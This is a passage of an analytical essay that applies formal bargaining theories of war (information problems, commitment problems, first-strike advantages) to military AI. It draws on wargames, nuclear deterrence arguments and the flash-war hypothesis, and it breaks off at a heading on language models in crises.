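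Fey and Ramsay prove this in general. The threshold is the difference between the two states' estimates of A's chance of winning when each state is at its strongest, here 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the combined cost of war is below the threshold, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. If it is at or above the threshold, at least one procedure can, though others may still fail. A wealthy third party could also cover the gap between the combined cost and the threshold, which is 0.1 of the stake in this example.

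This considerably strengthens the popular argument that lowering the costs of war makes it more likely. When states were uncertain only about costs, halving both sides' costs could leave the risk of war unchanged because it also reduced the uncertainty. Removing soldiers from the battlefield doesn't reduce uncertainty about strength. If automation lowers the costs of war and also makes strength harder to judge, both changes push states toward conditions in which nobody can guarantee peace. The theorem doesn't give the probability of war under those conditions, which could be small.

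Fey and Ramsay also assume that the two states start from the same beliefs about how good each side's weapons might be and then reason correctly. States may start from different beliefs about weapons that no one has used against an equal opponent, and Fearon found no clear case of leaders revising their beliefs because a rival stood firm.

In *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution argues that wars often begin when an aggressor wrongly expects a quick and easy victory, and that new technology often contributes to this belief. Germany's railways and industry encouraged it to expect a rapid defeat of France in 1914. The Bush administration hoped in 2003 that precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy. O'Hanlon thinks AI may be especially tempting because it could seem to let an attacker strike an enemy's leadership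 and command systems before they can respond.

His examples are all wars that happened, so they can't show how often leaders had the same confidence and kept the peace. Some also have little to do with technology. For example, he suggests that Vladimir Putin's mistake in 2022 may have come from the easy seizure of Crimea eight years earlier. But the pattern he describes would make mutual optimism worse than Fey and Ramsay's theory allows, because an overconfident leader assumes that a defiant rival is mistaken.

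### What surveillance and prediction can clear up

AI could also help governments see an attack coming and judge each other's forces more accurately, by searching satellite images, radio traffic and radar tracks. If this narrowed the gap between their estimates, it would be easier for them to reach a settlement.

Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), in *Deterrence by Detection*, worry that China or Russia could seize allied territory before the United States could respond, leaving Washington to accept the loss or start a much larger war. They propose using uncrewed aircraft for continuous surveillance. They argue that a government is less likely to attempt such a grab if it knows that others are always watching and can publicise what it does. Earlier warning would also give defenders time to gather their forces.

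Under one proposal, an estimated 92 long-endurance aircraft could cover six areas, including the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea, the Baltics and the Black Sea. The aircraft already exist, and flying them would cost about $1.4 billion a year. In an article on the proposal, Mahnken and Kim (2020) point out that the network would also need algorithms to pick out military activity from the pictures.

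The plan is useful mainly for reducing surprise and does much less to reveal strength. A drone over the Taiwan Strait can film ships loading in port, but the footage won't show how well their targeting software works. Mahnken and colleagues themselves call the idea "far from a panacea". Emily Harding, writing for CSIS in December 2021, argued that it had two critical flaws, insufficient technical capability and no credible will to respond. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, although the United States had declassified and published intelligence about the coming attack. Detection gave Ukraine and its supporters warning, but it didn't deter Moscow.

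AI will also help the side that is hiding. The RAND researchers expect armed forces to build what they call "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys and fake radio traffic and moves real units when satellites aren't overhead. No known method is guaranteed to combine reports from many sensors into one picture quickly as the problem grows, so more computing power may not be enough to defeat cheap deception. If the researchers are right, governments could have far more data about a rival and still not know where its forces are.

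The best evidence that AI needn't destabilise a crisis comes from CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an experiment that used two wargames in early 2023. Twenty-nine players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, acted for Green, a fictional nuclear power. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening Green's ally Orange. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups whose briefings differed in one item. One group received an intelligence estimate that Purple's AI capabilities were roughly equal to Green's, while the other learned that Purple's capabilities were unknown.

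Purple's moves were scripted and grew more violent over three rounds. In the first, a crisis, players chose three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple struck targets across Orange and Green, including early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The groups were similar on most measures. They used much the same mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and military force, applied about the same overall pressure, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. Their choice of targets in Purple's military networks also didn't differ significantly. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

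The one statistically significant difference came in the final round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose limited strikes that left a way out, while players who didn't know them chose a harder conventional response, hoping a strong blow would end the fighting. Even in the first round, 60 percent of the uninformed group's choices were medium-strength moves, made partly to test the rival, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's.

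With only about 15 players in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so the similar results elsewhere are weak evidence that AI has no effect. The single positive result is also uncertain, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. If they were independent, there was about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But the result is more credible because the players said they were hitting harder to compensate for what they didn't know.

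The games tested how ignorance of a rival's AI affects players, and it seems to have made them more aggressive once fighting had begun. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games didn't test whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous. Purple followed a script and couldn't accept a deal, so the games also provide no evidence on whether better information helps two governments reach one.

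Lindsay doubts that better information would settle the matter. He argues that AI can affect everything in the bargaining model at once: the power to win, the cost of fighting, what states demand and how uncertain they are. Governments want more power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but can't have them all to the same degree. Keeping a new capability secret preserves power but adds to the rival's uncertainty, while revealing it does the reverse. A government's choice depends on its politics. Lindsay writes that AI may help assess intelligence but can't decide what is worth killing and dying for or how much risk to accept.

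He concludes that the effect of AI on war is indeterminate, which counts against confident predictions of either peace or robot wars. But the incentives don't look evenly balanced. Each state gains by seeing more of its rival and showing less of itself, so a government that invests in AI to find enemy forces also has good reason to invest in hiding its own.

### Proving strength without giving it away

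Some scholars expect the worst uncertainty to be temporary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies mainly in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. During this period, states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Progress in AI is harder to observe than missile numbers because it lies in datasets, private code and computing centres. Kreps compares the situation with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

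She therefore thinks that moving quickly through this period could be safer than a slow and secretive race, if rivals can follow each other's progress. Once through it, very capable AI might help governments foresee how the other side would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's forecast is more accurate, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will also have had little time to learn to interpret each other's actions.

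Kreps's argument depends on openness, but she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She suggests methods such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, which could give a rough idea of how much AI a country is building. They wouldn't reveal small differences in combat strength, such as whether one of its fighters is a match for nine drones or eleven.

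Public claims about AI are a poor guide to a rival's military strength. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, advises a state that leads the race not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival. But he notes that companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate it, because large claims attract investment, and that governments have much less influence over what people believe about AI.

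An arms control treaty could in principle let inspectors check what each side has. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same volume why this is unusually difficult for AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Two features of AI together cause the problem. Its military and civilian versions look almost the same, so a state can disguise weapons work as ordinary business. AI also runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because reactors are a separate industry, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

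Vaynman and Volpe expect automation to also make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. A crewless warship needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship. Software could also turn a network of farm-survey drones into a reconnaissance swarm within hours. Rivals trying to estimate A's strength would then be unsure even how many machines to count.

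One proposed solution is a cartel of the leading states and companies that would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, through measures such as special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks. Its proponents cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Neither government had made the change for the sake of arms control.

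Vaynman and Volpe accept that such a cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. Even then, it would solve only part of the problem. A watermark could help a rival count drones by identifying their software as military, but the rival would have to see the software perform to learn how lethal the drones were. The owner would be reluctant to allow that, for the reasons Lindsay gives.

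## Shifting power and preventive war

Two states that agree exactly on how strong each of them is can still go to war if they also agree that the balance is about to change. In the basic bargaining model, a state that grows stronger gets better terms, and war is no more likely than before. But that result only compares the situations before and after the change. While the change is under way, the declining state may fight a preventive war, attacking before its chances get worse.

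The rising state would like to prevent such a war by promising not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. If B settles for 0.4 of the strait today because it is weak, nothing will stop it from demanding 0.55 once it could expect to win that much by force.

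### How large the shift has to be

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out when this becomes bad enough to cause a war. Suppose the strait yields tolls every year, and set the total value of all its future tolls to 1. Let d be the weight the two states put on the years after the shift in power, and 1 − d the weight they put on the time before it. (In the earlier model of demands, d meant something else.) A's chance of winning is p1 today and will fall to p2.

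If A fights today, it expects p1 − c_A. If it waits, B can hand over all the tolls until the shift, which are worth 1 − d. After the shift, B could get 1 − p2 − c_B by fighting, so it won't leave A with more than p2 + c_B. A therefore attacks when

p1 − c_A > (1 − d) + d(p2 + c_B).

For very patient states d is close to 1, the tolls collected before the shift hardly count, and the condition becomes

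p1 − p2 > c_A + c_B.

A attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. B would concede more to avoid this, but it would have to make the extra concessions in later years, when it would no longer have any reason to. Powell measures the losses from war as the fraction of the stake that war destroys, which changes the algebra slightly but not the logic.

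The table shows what happens when A's chance of winning is about to drop from 0.60 to 0.45.

| Cost of war to each side | What A expects from fighting now | The most B will concede later | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Yes, if d is above 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.46 | Yes, if d is above 0.76 |

Halving both states' costs of fighting turns a dispute they could have settled into a war, even though neither has private information or makes a mistake. The popular argument that cheaper fighting leads to war holds up better here than in the earlier model of demands, because this model has no uncertainty for lower costs to reduce.

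The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose leaders discount the future by 5 percent a year and war costs each side 0.05. If A's chance of winning falls all at once after one year, A can get at most one year of full tolls and half the tolls after that, which is worth 0.525. It expects 0.55 from war, so it attacks. If its chance instead falls by 0.05 a year for three years, B can give it full tolls for those three years and half after that. This is worth about 0.57 to A, so the two can stay at peace.

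The condition depends on A's cost of war today and B's cost after the shift, so B's plans to automate can give A a reason to attack before B has built anything. With costs of 0.1 each, A doesn't attack. But suppose A learns that B's cost will fall to 0.04 by the time the balance has shifted. B will then concede no more than 0.49 later, and a very patient A prefers the 0.50 it can expect from fighting today.

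Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because A can strike in time only if it sees the shift coming. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s, where ministers became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they learned more about what he wanted. Days before the war, Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way to accommodate him.

A concession can also shift power, for instance when one side gives up a mountain pass that the other can use for its next attack. Powell finds that this makes war certain only if the pass is very valuable. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, holding the pass must raise the new owner's chance of winning by at least a quarter. Advanced chips are a modern equivalent, since letting a rival buy them strengthens its armed forces as well as its companies. But chip sales probably shift the balance gradually, and the seller can stop them.

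### Whether AI could shift power that fast

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, 2025) applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Delaney estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Such an advantage could come from explosive economic growth, new weapons, or the means to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. By definition, other countries, even acting together, could not then hold the leading country to its earlier promises.

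In Powell's terms, A's later chance of winning (p2) and B's cost of fighting (c_B) would both drop to almost nothing. If A is very patient, has an even chance of winning today and expects to have none after the shift, it would attack even if war cost it 0.4 of the stake. Delaney thinks that A could happily live with B's superintelligence if B could guarantee to share the wealth and leave others alone, so the danger comes from the lack of such a guarantee.

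Delaney suggests two ways to supply one. Much better lie detection might show that leaders sincerely intend to keep a treaty, but it couldn't show whether their successors would. Or the AI might refuse to help its own country overpower others. That would reassure A only if A knew how B had trained the system and that nobody would retrain it later, which again raises the inspection problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

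One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably undermine a nuclear deterrent. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to spread as slowly as those of computers did. If so, A might never see a moment when it had to act.

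Measurements from 2026 suggest that leads are short. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and the research group's index of general ability showed an average gap of four months from January. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, reported that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March and that the United States and China had swapped first place several times since early 2025.

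These figures compare models anyone can download with models that companies don't release for download, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Both countries also have models the public hasn't seen, and a security expert told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could therefore be larger or smaller.

Rivals can also copy American advances. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries can copy the reasoning of the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in July that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems.

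Military strength depends on more than AI models, and the evidence on China's position is mixed. Chinese academics admit in their writing that the country can't currently close the overall gap in military AI, a researcher at Tsinghua University says in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). But one Taiwan-based analyst thinks China may already be ahead in AI for drone swarms, and Chinese state television has shown a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little because armed forces need years to turn new software into a battlefield advantage.

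A rival can watch some of those years of preparation. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes China's ambitions using thousands of procurement requests that its armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Ordinary military production may matter more to the balance of power than any algorithm, and it is also slow and visible. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, a Washington consultancy found in December 2026 that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does.

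If a lead does translate quickly into military strength, even a short one can create a motive for preventive war. Suppose B's lead raises its chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.55 for six months, after which A catches up. A has little reason to fight over half a year of worse terms. But B now expects its own chance to fall by 0.15, which exceeds the combined cost of war if each side loses 0.05, so B has a motive to attack before A catches up. Vaynman and Volpe expect leads to be short, and they think uncertainty about how large and lasting a lead is will discourage leaders from gambling on it.

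The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that current systems are unlikely to cause a large and sudden shift of power between the United States and China. It is weaker evidence about Delaney's case, in which AI improves itself and one country pulls away within months, because a six-month gap today doesn't rule that out.

### What nuclear weapons change

In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let one great power dominate another. However good an invader's AI-guided drones are, he says, invading a country stays dangerous as long as that country can retaliate against the invader's cities. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so winning on the battlefield doesn't make the winner safe. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons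 make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

AI would undo this only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon expects neither from AGI, which he defines very broadly to include everything from today's language models to superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If success took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent likely to work, the attack would have about a 37 percent chance of success. Real steps aren't independent, and some failures would be harmless, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't tell what it was. AI can learn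 to manage air traffic because planes fly every day, but there are no data on disarming a nuclear power.

The defender can make the search harder with cheap decoys, which AI may make more convincing. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that telling real launchers from decoys can become a problem no computer could solve in time.

Randomization is another defence. If a general picks a launcher's route by flipping a coin in a private room, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out, though an attacker may still spot the launcher on the road. Missiles that change course unpredictably pose the same problem for a missile shield.

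An attacker might try to cut the enemy's communications instead. Fearon thinks this would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Armed forces can also isolate their nuclear networks more strictly and use printed tables of random codes.

Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't protect an attacker from nuclear weapons, because a state can deliver them by other means. It could smuggle small devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into ports on uncrewed submarines. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

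These arguments are strong for a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal, but a state with a small one may not have the countermeasures ready in time. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as currently deployed, and that the race to restore them could be dangerous. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, including those of the officers who guard the weapons, though he thinks a state facing such AI would have worse problems.

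In Powell's condition, the nuclear threat is part of the cost of war. If war would cost each side 0.9 of the stake, the combined cost is 1.8, and since a chance of winning can't fall by more than 1, no shift in power is large enough to justify an attack. But the costs are shares of the stake, and if A thinks its independence is at risk, the stake might be worth three times as much to both sides. The costs would then be 0.3 each, and a fall of more than 0.6 would be enough to justify an attack. So Delaney's argument depends on whether a rival's AI could take away A's ability to retaliate, which Fearon denies.

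Fearon thinks war is still possible despite nuclear weapons. In his account, they turn a serious conflict between great powers into an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more can win even if it has the weaker army. The risk of nuclear war grows with how much both sides care, and he names Taiwan and Kashmir among the issues that could raise it. A leader who believes that a war fought by machines will stay below the nuclear level may also expect costs much lower than 0.9, and Powell's condition applies to the costs leaders expect.

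Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. That would make it less promising to attack a rival before it grows stronger. And if both sides suspect that hackers have got into their systems, neither can be sure that a complex operation will work, which he calls a mild force for peace.

### False beliefs about a coming lead

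A government's actions depend on the shift in power it expects, even if that shift never comes. In the same collection, Karl Mueller defines the danger as an attack meant to stop a rival's "real or imagined progress" towards advanced AI. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more to peace than how fast it actually advances.

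Suppose A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.60 to 0.55, and each side would lose 0.05 of the value of the stakes by fighting. The two states can settle, but if A wrongly believes its chance will fall to 0.45, it attacks. B can't easily correct the mistake, since a denial proves nothing and opening its laboratories would give away its secrets.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build new weapons rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see that decision, the threat of attack should deter a state from building them. If the rival can't, it may attack without firm evidence, and may hit a country that isn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Software is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, so the same mistake seems at least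 as likely with AI.

Attacks of this kind can stop short of invasion, and Mueller lists sabotage, cyberattacks, assassinations and missile strikes on data centres, chip factories or power supplies. Some of these cost so little that a state may try them even if they will probably fail. The state may also hope that nobody can prove it was responsible, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Such attacks avoid the nuclear destruction that rules out a full-scale war, but the victim may escalate.

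Mueller is still fairly optimistic. Governments have often hated and feared each other, yet wars between states are rare, and leaders tend to avoid risks they can see are large. China might also prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. That would fit Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy rather than build AGI.

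A worried rival could still feel the kind of desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. Mueller suggests several ways to lower the risk, but they conflict with each other. Hardening data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but leaving them exposed could reassure a rival that it can punish bad behaviour later. Threatening retaliation may deter an attack, but the forces that make the threat believable may also frighten the rival.

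### Rivals without nuclear weapons

Fearon limits his argument to states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help an early adopter take territory from a state without that ability, or marginal territory from a state that has it. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Taiwan, Ukraine and Iran can all build or buy AI-enabled weapons in large numbers, and none of them is known to have nuclear weapons. The first three have defense treaties with the nuclear-armed United States, but that protection depends on its willingness to risk its own cities. Taiwan, Ukraine and Iran have no comparable treaty.

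China and Taiwan are the most worrying pair. In January 2026 a Chinese surveillance drone spent four minutes over Pratas, an island Taiwan controls. This was possibly the first confirmed violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Analysts regarded such operations as rehearsals for a conflict.

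Suppose Beijing put its chance of taking Taiwan at 0.60 now and at 0.45 once Taiwan had a large force of cheap drones. Taiwan would be safer after the build-up, especially if Fearon is right that drones favour the defender, but Beijing would have a reason to attack before it was complete. Beijing would wait if war cost each side 0.1 and might not if war cost each side 0.05. Possible American intervention raises Beijing's expected cost and lowers its chance of winning, and Beijing has a reason to wait if it expects intervention to become less likely. Taiwan could reduce the danger by building up gradually or by hiding the drones until they were ready, though a government may attack merely because it suspects a secret build-up.

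In some rivalries, such as the one between Armenia and Azerbaijan, neither side has nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally. In these rivalries, the costs in Powell's condition are soldiers, money, damage and lost support at home, and automation can reduce several of these at once.

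## Faster decisions and the advantage of striking first

Preventive war comes from fear about the coming years, but in a crisis a government may be more afraid of the next few hours, because the side that attacks first could destroy much of the other's force on the ground. Armed forces want machines partly for their speed, which could make a surprise attack more rewarding and lead governments to choose a war they would otherwise avoid. That speed could also let machines start fighting before any leader has decided to.

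### When attacking first pays

In the earlier examples, A's chance of winning didn't depend on who started the war. Suppose now that A wins with probability 0.60 if it attacks first, but 0.45 if B does. If war costs each side 0.1 of the stake, A expects 0.50 from attacking first, so it won't accept less than that in a settlement. B wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks first, so it expects 0.45 and won't let A have more than 0.55. Neither side gains by attacking if A's share of the stake is between 0.50 and 0.55.

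If war costs each side only 0.05, A expects 0.55 from attacking first and B expects 0.50. They would need 1.05 between them to hold back, and there is only 1 to divide. Writing p_F for A's chance of winning when A attacks first and p_S for its chance when B does, no settlement survives if

p_F − p_S > c_A + c_B.

| Cost of war to each side | What A expects from attacking first | What B expects from attacking first | Settlements both prefer to attacking |
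|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A gets between 0.50 and 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.47 | A gets between 0.52 and 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | None |

Like Fearon's gunslingers, both states could promise not to attack, but each would gain by breaking the promise, even though neither has made a mistake or hidden anything.

Fear can start a war even when there is a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the stake, and A holds 0.525 of it. A expects a net 0.50 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does. If A believes it can strike before B, it does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance that B is about to attack is above one in seven. The same threshold applies to B. If each side's losses are 0.08, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. Baliga and Sjöström found this kind of mutual fear when the losses from conflict are small and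 the first-strike advantage is large. If moving first brought no advantage, A would lose nothing by waiting, however suspicious it was.

### Whether drones and swarms reward the attacker

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that swarms of autonomous weapons will tempt states to attack first. Swarms spare soldiers, cost little and can overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these advantages would change much by itself, but they think that together they create a strong incentive to strike first. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, a type that fighter jets can release in flight. Drones this small carry only a few hundred grams, but that is enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader.

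Lanchester's square law suggests how much surprise could matter. Two forces of 950 identical drones are evenly matched. But if one side destroys 190 of the other's drones, a fifth of the force, before they take off, it would then be able to destroy the remaining 760 and still have 570 of its own.

Two attacks in June 2025 showed that small drones can deliver such a surprise. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hit bombers parked in the open at Russian airfields. Later that month Israel opened its attack on Iran partly by striking air defences with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country.

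The ground war in Ukraine suggests the opposite. Drones constantly watch the front line and hit vehicles many kilometres behind it, so troops who mass for an assault suffer heavy losses before they reach the enemy. This supports Fearon's guess that AI will favour defenders. But a weapon that favours the defender once a war is under way can still give an advantage to whoever starts it, and the condition above depends only on how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first.

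The advantage of striking first depends partly on how much it raises the chance of winning, which may be very little even when a surprise attack does a great deal of damage. Russia kept bombarding Ukraine after losing some of its bombers in a surprise attack. A surprise may also work only once, because the victim then moves its aircraft under cover and learns how the attacker's software behaves.

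Surprise seems to help drone attacks most when the targets are exposed and slow to replace, such as bombers, radars and command posts. Cheap drones stored in hundreds of warehouses are a poor target for a first strike. Two AI-capable states that relied mostly on such drones might therefore have less reason to strike first than two states with a few large air bases. But AI-capable states are likely to have both dispersed drones and large air bases for many years.

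Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation outweighs any plausible first-strike advantage, unless the first strike could destroy the other side's nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer think that swarms could attack launchers, sensors and command systems, and that this possibility alone would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if an attacker had little confidence in success.

### How a flash war would start

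Altmann and Sauer also fear a war that neither government wants. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None*. An order to a remotely piloted aircraft can take a few seconds to arrive, and the operator may need minutes to think. In this argument, a machine that decides for itself has an advantage over one that waits, so each side has a reason to take the operator out of the decision.

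A government may let machines make lethal decisions even if it would rather not. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would do so only in areas that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he accepted that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was less cautious.

Suppose that in a serious crisis, both sides send drone swarms into the same strait. Each swarm's software must judge within a fraction of a second whether the other is attacking, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm might mistake sunlight glinting on metal for a rocket's flame, or a drone might malfunction and swerve. One swarm fires, and the other fires back. Neither government could have tested this encounter, because neither has the other's software. By the time an officer understands what is happening, the swarms may have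 destroyed dozens of machines and hit a ship, and each government may believe that the other started it.

Scharre emphasises that copies of the same software share the same flaws. A thousand identical drones could all make the same mistake at once, unlike nervous soldiers along a border, who make different mistakes at different times.

Programs have already interacted in ways their owners didn't expect. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price just below the rival's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent per round, and the book reached 23.7 million dollars before someone stepped in. This took weeks, so the cause was a lack of supervision rather than speed.

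Speed mattered much more in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. A five-second halt in one important futures contract helped prices recover.

Stock exchanges can halt automated trading during a crash, and they have cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above two states can stop both sides' machines at once. Military losses such as the sinking of a ship also can't be undone afterwards.

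In other ways, the comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger. The trading programs were all connected to the same market, so each sale changed the prices that every other program responded to. A clash in one strait doesn't set off missile batteries a thousand kilometres away unless someone has linked them. Swarms also run out of drones and ammunition. Unlike a crash in share prices, which is itself the disaster, a clash between swarms becomes a war only if governments go on fighting.

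The flash-war argument is therefore a strong explanation of how a sudden clash could start, but a weaker one of how a war could. A clash could lead to war through the first-strike advantage. In the example above, A attacks once it thinks the chance that B is about to attack is above one in seven. Many governments would put the chance higher than that after a burst of unexplained fire sank a ship.

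### How governments have contained incidents

Governments have often had good reason to suspect an attack and have still held back. During and after the Cold War, American and Soviet or Russian warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack, including one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and another by a training tape fed into the system. Altmann and Sauer attribute the good outcomes to human judgement and time. Bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, so people could recheck the warnings and, from 1963, use the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

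Governments have also contained incidents in which people died. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days after their emergency landing. It released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the loss. The collision was sudden, but the two governments had days to decide what it meant. Governments could also take days to respond to an equally sudden clash between machines, unless they feared a further attack.

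Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, works through five imagined crises and finds that autonomous weapons could ease or worsen them. In one, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Moscow blames a faulty targeting system. Nobody can check the claim, but if the United States doesn't want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, it can accept that no one is to blame and call for inspections instead of retaliating.

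An attacker could also claim a malfunction, so the claim proves nothing. It can still give a government that already wants to avoid war a respectable reason to do so. It doesn't help against a government looking for a pretext, and Leys accepts that leaders might hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway to protect their credibility.

In another of these crises, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone over the South China Sea to protect a crewed fighter. No one dies, so there is less pressure for revenge. But leaders also send out more patrols, because they no longer risk pilots. Leys concludes that such crises may become "more likely but less dangerous". The overall risk of war could rise or fall. If clashes became five times as common and each was a third as likely to lead to war, the total risk would rise by two thirds.

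In the article's worst case, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and both sides then destroy each other's communication satellites. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but the submersibles can't receive the news, and one sinks a cruiser. China breaks off the talks. Autonomy creates a commitment problem here, because a government that can't call off its weapons can't promise peace. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they work without a radio link, so this problem comes with one of the weapons' main advantages.

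These are thought experiments, and Leys says there is almost no real evidence on autonomous weapons in crises. He also doubts that experience will remove the uncertainty, partly because a perfectly predictable weapon is easy to beat. Armed forces also keep replacing their software, so what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next version.

### Evidence from a wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in an imagined crisis in East Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The report concludes that machines are worse than people at reading an opponent's signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. For example, software that looks only for threats may not register a rival ship's slight turn away, which a captain may recognise as a concession.

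This wargame supports the flash-war argument, but it is a single game about systems that mostly don't exist yet. Its result depends partly on the organizers' assumptions about how the machines would behave. It is better evidence that experienced people find such escalation plausible than that it will happen. The players had also given their weapons more autonomy to show resolve, so some of the danger came from deliberate human choices.

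### Language models in crises

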